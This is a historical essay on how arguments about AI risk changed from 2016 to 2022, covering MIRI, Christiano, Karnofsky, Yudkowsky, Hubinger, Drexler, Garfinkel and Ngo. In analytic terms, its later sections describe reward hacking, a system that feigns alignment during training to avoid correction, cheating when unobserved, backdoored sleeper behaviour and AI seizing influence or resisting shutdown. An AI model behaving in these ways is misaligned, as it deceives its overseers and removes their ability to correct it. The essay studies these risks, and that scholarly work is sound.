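In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, written on the assumption that advanced AI might resemble the machine learning systems of the day. Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, about half of its research team, were to spend most of their time on it. In July they and Yudkowsky published a list of eight problems. One was to make a system detect when its training examples fit more than one rule. In Yudkowsky's story about camouflaged tanks, the photographs could have taught the network to recognise either tanks or cloudy weather. A network with this ability would have detected the ambiguity and prompted its users to choose between the two.

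Another of the problems was to make a system pursue a goal without pursuing it to extremes. Taylor had proposed a "quantilizer" for this in 2015. It starts with the actions that a person might take, ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. The worst case is that every disastrous action is in the top fraction, so:

chance of disaster ≤ chance that the person would cause one ÷ *q*

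If a person would choose a disastrous action once in a million times, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do so at most once in 10,000 times. An ordinary maximiser would choose that action every time if it scored highest. But a quantilizer that makes 10,000 decisions a day could cause a disaster daily. Its designers also need a good model of what people would do, which Taylor didn't have, though a network trained on human writing comes fairly close to being one.

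The three researchers had stopped working on the agenda by the end of 2017, while MIRI kept working on idealised agents. In April 2017 MIRI reported that its staff had become moderately more inclined to expect AGI before 2035, partly because of progress in the field. They disagreed with one another, though, and still thought it could easily take longer.

A year and a half later, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default, and described some of the work it had begun in 2017. One aim was to find entirely new foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start, instead of training networks by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step. So MIRI had taken the success of deep learning seriously and concluded that people needed a different method. For this plan to work, someone had to find that method and make it competitive before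 companies with far more money reached advanced AI through gradient descent.

In December 2020 MIRI wrote that this effort had largely failed, because neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to continue. In January 2024 it announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. By late 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time members on its communications team, supported only a small amount of technical alignment research, and was calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

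MIRI's verdict in 2020 applied only to its search for new foundations. One employee, giving a personal opinion in late 2025, called the work on idealised agents "a slam dunk at the time" because researchers elsewhere had taken up many of its ideas. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI and the employee may both be right, because good theoretical research can still fail to make anyone safer.

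### Christiano's case for working on known methods

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked with MIRI on logic, set out a different plan in a November 2016 essay, "Prosaic AI Alignment". He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could do the kind of thinking people do quickly, and that developers could add simple components such as memory and train the whole system to do everything else.

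Christiano argued that this was the case most worth preparing for, though he did not claim it was certain to happen. If known methods were enough, AGI might arrive soon, leaving little time to prepare. Researchers could also run experiments on known methods but could only guess about unknown ones. Much of what they learned would probably still be useful if AGI needed some new idea. If they found that nobody could align prosaic AGI, they could give developers a concrete reason to slow down. He thought it was risky to wait for a better understanding of intelligence, because developers might build AGI without one.

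He had proposed a method earlier that year. Suppose a person can reliably judge an assistant's work on tasks that take a minute. The developer trains a first assistant on those judgements. The person then splits a harder task into pieces, gives them to many copies of the assistant, and combines the results. This team is slow but can do more than the person alone, so the developer uses it to judge and train a second, faster assistant. Many copies of the second assistant help train a third, and so on. He hoped each assistant would remain on the person's side because a team the person trusted had trained it.

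A small flaw in the first assistant could grow at every step. An assistant might also fail to see when it needed help. In a LessWrong discussion in March 2016, a supporter of the approach said that an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than his employer can still understand that he should defer to the employer on philosophy. A critic asked how such an employee would recognise a philosophical question, since most people don't notice when they ought to be confused about ethics. This objection applies to any assistant that has to recognise the limits of its own judgement, however it is built.

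In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies developing advanced AI, published an experiment in which people taught a system a goal that they could not easily write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one each time. A neural network learned to give each clip a score that would predict these choices:

chance that the person prefers clip A = *e*^(score of A) ÷ (*e*^(score of A) + *e*^(score of B))

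If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts about a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, the training procedure lowers A's score and raises B's. Another network learned to control the robot in ways that earned high scores. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

Nobody had to write an explicit function describing a good backflip, so this was a practical way around the value specification problem for a simple task. But in another of the team's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, because the person judging it rewarded what looked like a grasp. Better judges could catch such a simple trick, but they might miss a more capable system's mistakes, so Christiano wanted assistants to help with the judging.

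### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Christiano had also published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Most of them worked on machine learning at Google or OpenAI. They described accidents that could happen with the methods their colleagues already used, and said that people could discuss these productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Their five problems were avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming the reward, supervising work that takes a lot of effort to check, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training.

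"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated side effects with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this is the quickest way across the room. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for cleaning up a spill and loses one point for each second it takes. The direct route breaks the vase and takes 10 seconds, for a score of 90. Going around the vase takes 15 seconds, for a score of 85, so the robot takes the direct route. Its designer could subtract 20 points for breaking a vase, but would then have to think of everything else in the room that could break.

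A more general solution is to penalise any change to the room:

score = reward for the task − penalty × amount of change

If breaking the vase counts as 20 points' worth of change, the direct route now scores 70, and the robot goes around. But the robot also loses points when someone else changes the room, so it has a reason to stop a child from taking out toys. To avoid this, the designer can compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The child would have taken out the toys anyway, so the robot no longer loses points for them.

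The designer still has to decide how to measure change. Wiping up the spill and stirring the air are both changes, while deleting a file may matter enormously even if the change looks small. Amodei and his colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem, but they suggested that a robot could learn which changes to avoid on one task and apply this to others. They also considered penalising the robot for gaining the ability to cause harm, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not intend to spill it.

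Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2009, that a system is indifferent to anything left out of its goal, when he imagined a future shaped by every human value except boredom. The cleaning robot example reached people who would have ignored a story about superintelligence, and it let them test possible solutions on small systems. But a solution that works for a robot and a vase may fail for a system that understands how its designers measure change and looks for ways around that measure.

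In December 2016 OpenAI published an example of a system exploiting its reward in a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's researchers had trained the system to maximise the score, expecting it to finish the race. Players also earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The system had pursued a badly chosen goal much as the early arguments predicted, though it posed no danger and its developers noticed immediately.

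Several of these researchers had come to AI risk from machine learning, like the outsiders who entered biomedical subfields. They cited Bostrom and MIRI but defined their problems using the ordinary tools of machine learning. The shift from studying idealised agents to studying trained networks therefore came partly from new people, though Christiano had worked on both.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

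The best-documented change of mind from these years is Holden Karnofsky's. In May 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. He doubted that donations to it would reduce the risk from AI, and one of his main objections was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it shows the best route but does not drive the car. Karnofsky expected people to build advanced AI as this kind of tool, which would recommend actions and let them decide.

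Bostrom replied to this idea in *Superintelligence*, arguing that a tool that searches widely enough for the best solution might recommend a plan that is harmful in ways its user cannot see. In 2016 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, added that people would have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents, because an AI that can act for itself, choose what to learn from and run its own experiments would usually outperform one that waits for instructions.

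In September 2016 Karnofsky published an essay about three important questions on which he had changed his mind, including AI risk. He had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, even if they hadn't written them down. After talking to many of them, he no longer thought so. He had come to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise, because the question combined technical and social issues that did not belong to any branch of computer science. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which gives away several hundred million dollars a year, and had made AI risk one of its priorities.

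In May 2016 he had also put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Recent progress in machine learning was one reason he took such dates seriously. But much of his change of mind came from learning that the expert rebuttals he had expected did not exist. He could have learned that even if AI had still consisted of hand-written rules, although fewer people would probably have been discussing the question.

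Karnofsky became much more worried without adopting MIRI's research programme. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, but wrote that its technical advisers had strong reservations. They thought the work they reviewed was about what an unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI also changed. In 2017 it gave a further $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had been very impressed by MIRI's work on mathematical probabilities.

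His account has limits as evidence. He wrote it after changing his mind, and people do not always know what persuaded them. He had also become close to some of the researchers who advised him. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that he shared a house with Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties may have exposed him to better arguments or made him less critical of the arguments he heard. Still, he published his position in 2012, then said in 2016 that he had been wrong and explained why, which is rare in the history of this subject.

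### Yudkowsky's view of neural networks after 2008

Yudkowsky's change of view is harder to date. In a 2010 discussion, he seemed to stop short of saying that the machine learning of the time could not produce general AI. He was scathing about projects that advertised themselves as AGI, but added that a sensible academic with part of the solution would just call the work AI.

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. During the match, a LessWrong user wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another user later recalled hearing from someone at MIRI that the match had surprised Yudkowsky.

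Yudkowsky made his own statement in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program learned without any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. But he wrote that "reality held a more extreme position than I did", and he thought the result supported his side of the debate with Robin Hanson because a simple design had overtaken centuries of human knowledge of Go within days, as he had said could happen with intelligence in general.

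Hanson replied that Go was a narrow task, and that he had never denied a program could quickly become very good at such a task. AlphaGo Zero could also play as many practice games as it needed, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas no such rule exists for running a company. The result was therefore fair evidence that AI does not always need human knowledge, but weak evidence that a general AI would improve as fast.

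By 2023 Yudkowsky expected deep learning to produce AI more intelligent than people. In a TED talk that April, he guessed that this would take "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman a few weeks before, he had treated his earlier doubts as a mistaken prediction and said that Gwern had been closer to the truth. A LessWrong user who searched his published writing that year could not work out when or why he had changed his mind.

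In January 2026 a commenter on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective ways of doing good, withdrew a claim that Yudkowsky had said on Facebook that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. The commenter had dated the exchange to 2015 or 2016 in one discussion and to around 2017 in another, and other users had objected that Yudkowsky rejected symbolic AI in print in 2008. After finding the old Facebook comments, the commenter posted an account of them and admitted misremembering important details. Yudkowsky's published doubts about neural networks are therefore not evidence that he preferred symbolic AI.

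Gwern defended Yudkowsky in 2023, arguing that he had never denied that neural networks could work and had objected mainly that they were black boxes which people would find extremely hard to make safe. Gwern thought Yudkowsky had been wrong about the timing, as had nearly everyone else who looked at neural networks in 2008, when they had succeeded at little more than recognising handwritten digits. In Gwern's view, only Shane Legg had foreseen when deep learning would take off, and even Legg had relied too much on discoveries about the brain. Gwern also asked critics to say which neural networks Yudkowsky was supposed to have ruled out, since the kind that succeeded was only one of many.

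Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter supports much of this defence. It describes a "nightmare scenario" in which people have powerful, mature techniques that can produce AI but not Friendly AI, and would have to redo decades of work to make AI safe. A few sentences earlier, it gives neural networks as an example of an unsuitable technique. Someone who believed this in 2006 should have become more worried when neural networks succeeded, so his later pessimism was not just an excuse he invented after failing to predict that success.

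However, the mistake mattered more than this defence suggests. An organisation that expects neural networks to matter in 2050 can reasonably spend ten years on the theory of ideal reasoners, but one that expects them to matter in 2020 should start studying them at once. MIRI waited until 2016 to put half its research team on machine learning, and those researchers soon left. Its defenders reply that it deliberately chose problems that would arise with any method, because nobody could know which method would succeed. That was a reasonable hedge in 2008, but it became harder to justify each year as neural networks kept outperforming other methods.

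## How the arguments for AI risk were rewritten, 2018 to 2022

By 2019 the people who worked on AI risk no longer agreed on why it was worth working on. At a conference that January, Richard Ngo, who called himself a newcomer to the field, noticed that the other attendees had very different reasons. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019), he counted at least six arguments, any of which a person could accept without the others. One was the old warning that a system which maximises anything is dangerous. Others were that nobody knows how to give a trained system a chosen goal, and that people may not be safe once AI gives them enormous power.

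### What later authors dropped

In May 2019, Adamczewski compared the newer arguments with the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Bostrom had argued that the danger came from misalignment, that AI would become far more capable in a sudden jump, and that catastrophe was the likely result.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on the sudden jump in capability. Without it, one AI would have trouble getting so far ahead of the others that nobody could resist it. People could also learn to align AI by trial and error, because early mistakes would not be fatal. And a treacherous turn would be less likely to surprise anyone, since weaker systems would already have tried to deceive people and failed.

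| Argument | Is misalignment the source? | Does it need a sudden jump? | Is catastrophe the likely result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Yes | No | People lose control of the future, which may or may not count as an existential catastrophe |
| Misuse, war between great powers, competition that erodes human values | No | No | Rarely |

Christiano and AI Impacts founder Grace stopped assuming a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still argued that AI could be misaligned. Other people made arguments that relied on neither assumption. Adamczewski noted that authors had generally worked out the newer arguments in less detail than the old one, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a particular person.

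The division is less tidy than in the table. One commenter pointed out that an early worry at MIRI, whether an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth, and that the newer worry about arms races is often based on the assumption that a sudden jump would benefit whoever made it first. Another commenter thought that many people who worried about a jump had always considered it less than 50% likely but bad enough to prepare for.

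Arguments for AI risk still cite many dangers. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists misaligned agents as one of ten. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, covers misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule as well as loss of control. MIRI has added to the sources of danger it names, but it still concludes that catastrophe, including human extinction, is highly likely by default.

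### Goals that training produces

A programmer who writes an AI's goal by hand may write the wrong one. In June 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) described how a trained system could have the wrong goal even if its developers had specified the right one.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) distinguishes systems that merely serve a purpose from systems that search for ways to achieve one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, whereas a chess program compares possible moves and picks the one that scores best. Training is also a search, for network weights that score well on whatever the developers reward. It might find a network that itself searches through plans and scores them by some internal measure. Nobody writes that measure, and it only has to lead to behaviour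 that scores well in training.

Suppose developers reward a network for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. If the developers then use the network in mazes with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate expertly to the furniture. It would still be good at reaching its target, unlike the network in Yudkowsky's tank story, which just gave wrong answers outside its training.

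Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the match between the developers' intentions and the reward, and "inner alignment" for the match between the reward and the network's own goal. Most earlier work on specifying human values was about outer alignment.

Why would training produce a network that searches, when it could produce one that just has good habits? Hubinger and colleagues offered a simple model:

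effort applied to each situation = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

Here *P* is the total training effort, *N* is the number of different situations the network must handle, *x* is how much searching the network does for itself, and *f*(*x*) is the training effort needed to enable that searching. Suppose each unit of search takes 10 units of training. If there are only 5 situations, using those 10 units to train ready-made habits gives each situation 2 units, more than the 1 unit each would get from search. With 1,000 situations, each gets only 0.01 units from habits, so search is far better. There is therefore more reason to expect a system to plan when its work is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model makes many questionable assumptions, such as that each situation needs a completely different response.

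Their most worrying case is a network that understands it is in training. In a simple example, a robot will run five times on a small grid. It wants to reach corner B as often as possible, but its developers want it to go to corner A. They will change its goal if it goes to B in either of the first two runs, and after that they will stop correcting it. If it goes to B on the first run, it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it will reach B three times, so a robot that knows all this will behave well until training ends.

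"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) used the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well in training to avoid being corrected, so that it can pursue a different goal later. The paper gave three conditions for this. The system must care about what happens after its weights next change, know roughly which behavior training rewards, and expect the threat of correction to end. The paper separated the question of whether this could happen from whether it was likely, and said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous planners of this kind.

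This argument depends on a training process that selects a system by its behaviour without checking its goal, so it would not apply to an AI with a hand-written goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggested writing the search part of a system by hand as a partial remedy. But the idea drew on earlier work. MIRI supported the research, and one of the five researchers, Scott Garrabrant, had led MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. People around MIRI already had a name, "optimization daemons", for unwanted planners that arise inside a larger search. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about evolved programs in 2006.

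The usual illustration is evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who sometimes choose to have no children. Christiano found it less convincing than MIRI did. He told AI Impacts that people could probably breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile, if they tried. Unlike evolution, developers can choose the goal they want a system to have, test for it and train again, although a deceptive system would pass the tests without having that goal.

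### A gradual loss of control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano thought failure would probably happen in two stages, while AI was in wide use and the economy was growing. He rejected the picture of a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

In the first stage, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime but not how safe people are. It can find ways to lower reported crime by trial and error, and eventually the most effective way is to discourage complaints and hide its failures. People notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. But as the systems become more complicated, people need other AI systems to find the problems, and they train those on measurable results too. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and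 many people will be getting richer.

The second stage is more violent. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because being useful is a good way to get influence. If developers respond by giving more power to systems that seem nice, they reward the appearance of being nice. Such systems might behave well for years and then stop doing so during a war or natural disaster, when people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once.

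Christiano wrote that none of these concerns were new, and that the worry about influence did not depend on the details of modern machine learning. It would also apply if engineers kept adjusting an automated company by hand until it performed well. The worry depends on trial and error producing sophisticated reasoning that nobody fully understands. In principle, someone could have raised it about symbolic AI, but unwanted behaviour is much easier to spot in a rule-based program that people can read.

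Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, commented that Christiano's essay misled readers into thinking its scenario involved no robot armies. A journalist at Vox had summarised the first stage as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman pointed out that if AI systems end up controlling the world against people's wishes, they must also control the weapons. In that respect the new story is closer to the old one than it looks. Christiano accepted that faster progress would make failure more like the picture he had started by rejecting. In an interview with Filan (2021), he compared the process to hiring 100 billion employees, who could eventually stop their employers from dismissing them.

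Christiano's estimate of the danger was lower than MIRI's. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, a number he described as made up. He thought that there might be no serious problem, that people might solve it by trying, or that they might refuse to build something they knew was dangerous. If each of these had an independent 50% chance of preventing the harm, all three would fail only one time in eight. He noted that they aren't independent, because an incompetent society would probably fail at several of them together.

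Christiano also named evidence that would make him more worried, such as a system that behaves nicely to gain people's trust and then betrays them despite modest efforts to prevent it. Readers can compare his later views with that statement to see whether he updated.

### AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent with goals, an idea that both Bostrom and Hubinger took seriously. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) traces this assumption to an idealised model of human decision makers. He thought people should instead look at where AI systems come from and what they do.

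Drexler's *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides from the conference that Ngo attended, sets out the argument in steps. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, such as translating a document. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so people can automate it piece by piece. As they do, AI technology improves faster, and the improved technology produces more services. Eventually, the services cover everything people want done, including the design of new services. Drexler argued that this whole system has the abilities people expect of general intelligence, although no single part needs to be a general agent with plans for the world.

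If he was right, AI could speed up its own development without any machine rewriting itself, and people could still decide what it was for. The remaining dangers would be more like those of other powerful technologies. Hubinger and colleagues cited the proposal as a possible way to avoid unwanted planners, because in their model search is less useful to a system with a narrow range of tasks.

The argument doesn't depend on neural networks. A company could offer hand-written programs as services too, and most software in 2005 worked that way. Deep learning made the argument more persuasive by producing systems such as AlphaGo that were superhuman at one task and useless at others.

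In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. Gwern had already made the obvious objection in 2016, that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. A second problem appeared within weeks, in February 2019, when OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several kinds of task without separate training for each. Its successors became general systems that their developers adapt to thousands of uses, which is almost the reverse of building a general system from specialised parts. Drexler later wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted quite well. It fits when people use one language model for many bounded tasks, but less well when a company gives a language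 model a long project and lets it choose the steps.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had found the arguments convincing when he first encountered them, and he still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on. But he thought the arguments had received too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and the many careers that depended on them.

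He objected partly because they relied on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy examples. He also saw little reason to expect one system to jump far ahead of the rest. If AI takes over tasks year by year, then by the time one system can do everything a person can, many systems will already be superhuman at most things. People should by then have seen smaller versions of any basic safety problem.

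Garfinkel also questioned whether the difficulty of stating human preferences would prevent developers from training AI systems to follow them. Developers had already trained networks to recognise faces, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a face.

He was also suspicious of arguments that most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power. If an aeroplane has 100 windows and each can be open or closed, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and only one has every window closed. It would be a mistake to predict from this that airlines will fly with open windows. People choose designs on purpose, so the risk depends on whether the process that produces AI favours harmless designs strongly enough to outweigh their rarity. Christiano had made almost the same point about tax software, noting that people manage to find a program that does their taxes even though very few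 possible programs do.

Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible than the older ones, but said that many consisted of little more than a couple of recent blog posts, and that he would not want to advise people to change careers on that basis.

Hubinger and colleagues, for example, had already answered his point about human preferences by applying to trained systems the old distinction between knowing what people want and wanting it. Their reply is sound, but making it means conceding that learning human values may be fairly easy, when the value specification problem had made that look almost impossible.

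The same distinction applies to the window example. An engineer can see an open window, but if a deceptive system and an honest one behave identically in every test, developers can't select the honest one, however much they want to. This doesn't show that deceptive systems would often arise, and nobody had good evidence on that question in 2020.

A commenter on Adamczewski's work argued that even if gradual progress lets people see a problem early, they may not fix it, because a slightly misaligned system can still be useful enough to sell. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, each starting a bitter political argument, with some countries banning the research and others accelerating it. Garfinkel had partly allowed for this, giving climate change as an example of a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly. He and Ngo also discussed gradual progress in *Commentary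 on AGI Safety from First Principles*, which is about Ngo's 2020 report. If there is a fast transition to one dominant AI, changing its goals matters enormously, but if many generations of AI gradually take over the economy, it is harder to say what anyone could do now that would predictably change the outcome. So gradual progress may lower the risk and also make early work on it less valuable.

Philosophers are still debating the power-seeking argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people elsewhere, and they say that exactly how strong the argument is remains under investigation.

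### A version for deep learning

Two years later, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) gave the fullest answer to Garfinkel's complaint about vagueness. They acknowledged that most earlier writing on AI risk used abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, and asked whether any version of the argument applied to deep learning. They assumed that developers would build AGI with much the same methods as the language models of the day, including further training on human feedback.

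They argue that because people reward what looks good to them, a system can get more reward by exploiting people's mistakes, as Christiano's robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp an object. As systems learn more about the world, they also learn about themselves, including who judges their work and what those judges tend to miss. A system can then behave well when it expects to be checked and cheat when it doesn't. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, the system may learn to stop cheating or to cheat more subtly, and developers can't tell which by watching its behaviour.

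Ngo and colleagues then moved from behaviour to goals. They expected training to favour goals that consistently correlate with reward, which may not be the goals developers want. If the people giving feedback share a false belief, for example, a system that aims to convince them will score higher than one that aims to tell the truth. Or a system might learn to value resources for their own sake because gathering them helped with so many tasks. In one small experiment they cite, researchers rewarded a system for opening boxes, which required keys, when keys were scarce. When the researchers later made keys plentiful, the system kept collecting keys it had no use for.

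Such goals might also extend to much bigger projects and longer periods than any in training. OpenAI had seen a similar effect when a model it trained to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. The rest of the argument is Omohundro's. A system with a wrong goal on that scale could pursue it better if it had more resources and wasn't switched off. It would also have a reason to score well in training, since a high score makes people trust it and leaves its goal unchanged.

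The argument combines a new account of how AI gets a bad goal with an old account of what it does next. The parts about human feedback and learned goals make no sense for an AI whose programmers typed in its goal, but the part about power would apply to that AI just as well. The argument also keeps the older idea of self-improvement, in the form of systems that automate research into better systems.

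Ngo and colleagues supported many steps of their argument with experiments, which few earlier authors had tried to do. In a later version they reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about things like its own design and training. They also cited a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained models to behave well or badly depending on the date, and found that in the largest models the bad behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that training may fail to remove a hidden tendency, but the researchers had put the tendency there themselves.

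The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that AI systems will plan towards goals of their own. Ngo and colleagues said it was an open question how much existing networks did this, and based their case on expecting networks to do it more as they became more capable. Someone who thinks a language model is better described as a bundle of habits can accept every experiment they cite and still reject their conclusion.

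### What the camps thought deep learning had taught them

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with Ngo, Christiano and several others, and MIRI published the exchanges. All the participants took AI risk seriously and had watched the same ten years of progress.

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo observed that AI had met several grand challenges, chess being the classic case, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. If this continued, he thought, AI might make important scientific discoveries, and perhaps help with alignment, before it became the kind of agent that seeks power. Yudkowsky replied that the danger was in the planning. A system able to find a workable plan for something really difficult, such as designing advanced nanotechnology, must be good at getting around obstacles, including people who try to correct it. In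 his view it hardly mattered whether the system was an agent or just printed out the plan. This argument does not depend on the AI's architecture, and Ngo's examples from deep learning could not refute it, because none of those systems had done anything so difficult.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly about how fast AI would take off. In 2018 Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. He argued that big jumps happen when few people are working on something. Once an industry is large, somebody has usually already built a slightly worse version of each new product, and deep learning was becoming a very large industry. Yudkowsky answered that start-ups regularly beat big companies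 that had every incentive to build the same thing first. He also thought that abilities could change suddenly even when measured progress was smooth. The error of language models at predicting text fell steadily as they grew, but nobody could tell from that curve when a model would become able to write a working program.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because they expected much the same from the next few years. They did find one question they disagreed on, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone evenly split between them should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky, based on this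 question alone. But the question was about how fast AI would improve, and the improvement wasn't especially sudden, since DeepMind's system had missed gold by one point a year earlier.

By then many researchers agreed with Christiano that progress would be gradual. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised AI Impacts' interviews with four optimists about AI safety, including himself and Christiano. He reported that the four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely. They also expected the wider machine learning community to fix problems as evidence of them appeared.

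### Why the arguments changed

In the discussion under his 2019 post, Ngo listed the changes he thought he had seen over the previous decade. People worried more about whether a trained system would acquire the intended goal, and less about an AI rewriting itself. More of them expected a slow takeoff. They took the alignment of systems built with known methods more seriously. Several people had also criticised the idea that any consistent agent must become an insatiable maximiser.

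He suggested that newcomers might have joined because of the original arguments and then disagreed with them, that the original proponents might have changed their minds, or that readers had misunderstood those proponents all along and only the emphasis had changed. He doubted that any one of these was the full explanation. Another participant suggested that the success of narrow AI had made self-improvement unnecessary to the argument. If taking over the world requires 5 specialised abilities rather than 500, people might build all 5 directly, without the AI having to invent any of them.

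Much of the shift towards slow takeoff came from newcomers. Yudkowsky was still defending fast takeoff in 2021. Christiano had been writing about alignment since about 2012, and in a 2014 essay he had described people gradually losing influence over the future, so he wasn't abandoning an old position in 2019. Garfinkel, who graduated from university in 2016, followed the path Ngo described, first being persuaded by the classic arguments and then turning against parts of them. A commenter on Adamczewski's work added that newcomers need not have been new to the subject. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger from AI was bad people using it, but nobody counted them as part of the field.

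The worry about learned goals has a different history. Yudkowsky had written in 2006 about training that produces the wrong goal, and people around MIRI helped develop the 2019 version. On this point, the early advocates have a good case that their beliefs stayed the same while the emphasis changed. One of them made that case to Ngo, pointing out that Yudkowsky had long ago tried to allow for flaws in human judgement, and that some people had wanted a single dominant AI partly because they feared the effects of competition among many. Ngo apologised for seeming to accuse individuals and said he had meant to describe the field as a whole.

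But a change of emphasis can still be a change of view. Someone who gives an argument one paragraph in 2006 and makes it the centre of the case in 2019 has probably come to think it more important. Deep learning was a good reason to think so, because it made it a practical possibility that an AI would have goals nobody had chosen. Progress in narrow AI can similarly explain the change in views on self-improvement, but not the criticism of maximisers, which was about logic and owed little to new AI systems.

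Original proponents who said they had changed their minds are the hardest to find. The clearest change of mind in these exchanges came from a newcomer, Ngo, who later added a note to his post saying that his views had shifted significantly. He now saw most of the arguments he had separated as parts of one "second species" argument, that people may lose control to AI much as other animals lost it to people.

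Ngo had warned that when a field keeps its conclusion but replaces its reasons, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. Yet people who worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s, before any had been built, might well have given several different arguments, some of which would look silly now, and they would have been right to worry. A commenter argued that even a field with a real problem would revise its arguments somewhat, so only an unusual amount of revision should count against it. Ngo replied that he had found more revision than he expected and had therefore lowered his opinion of the original arguments from absolutely incredible to very, very good.

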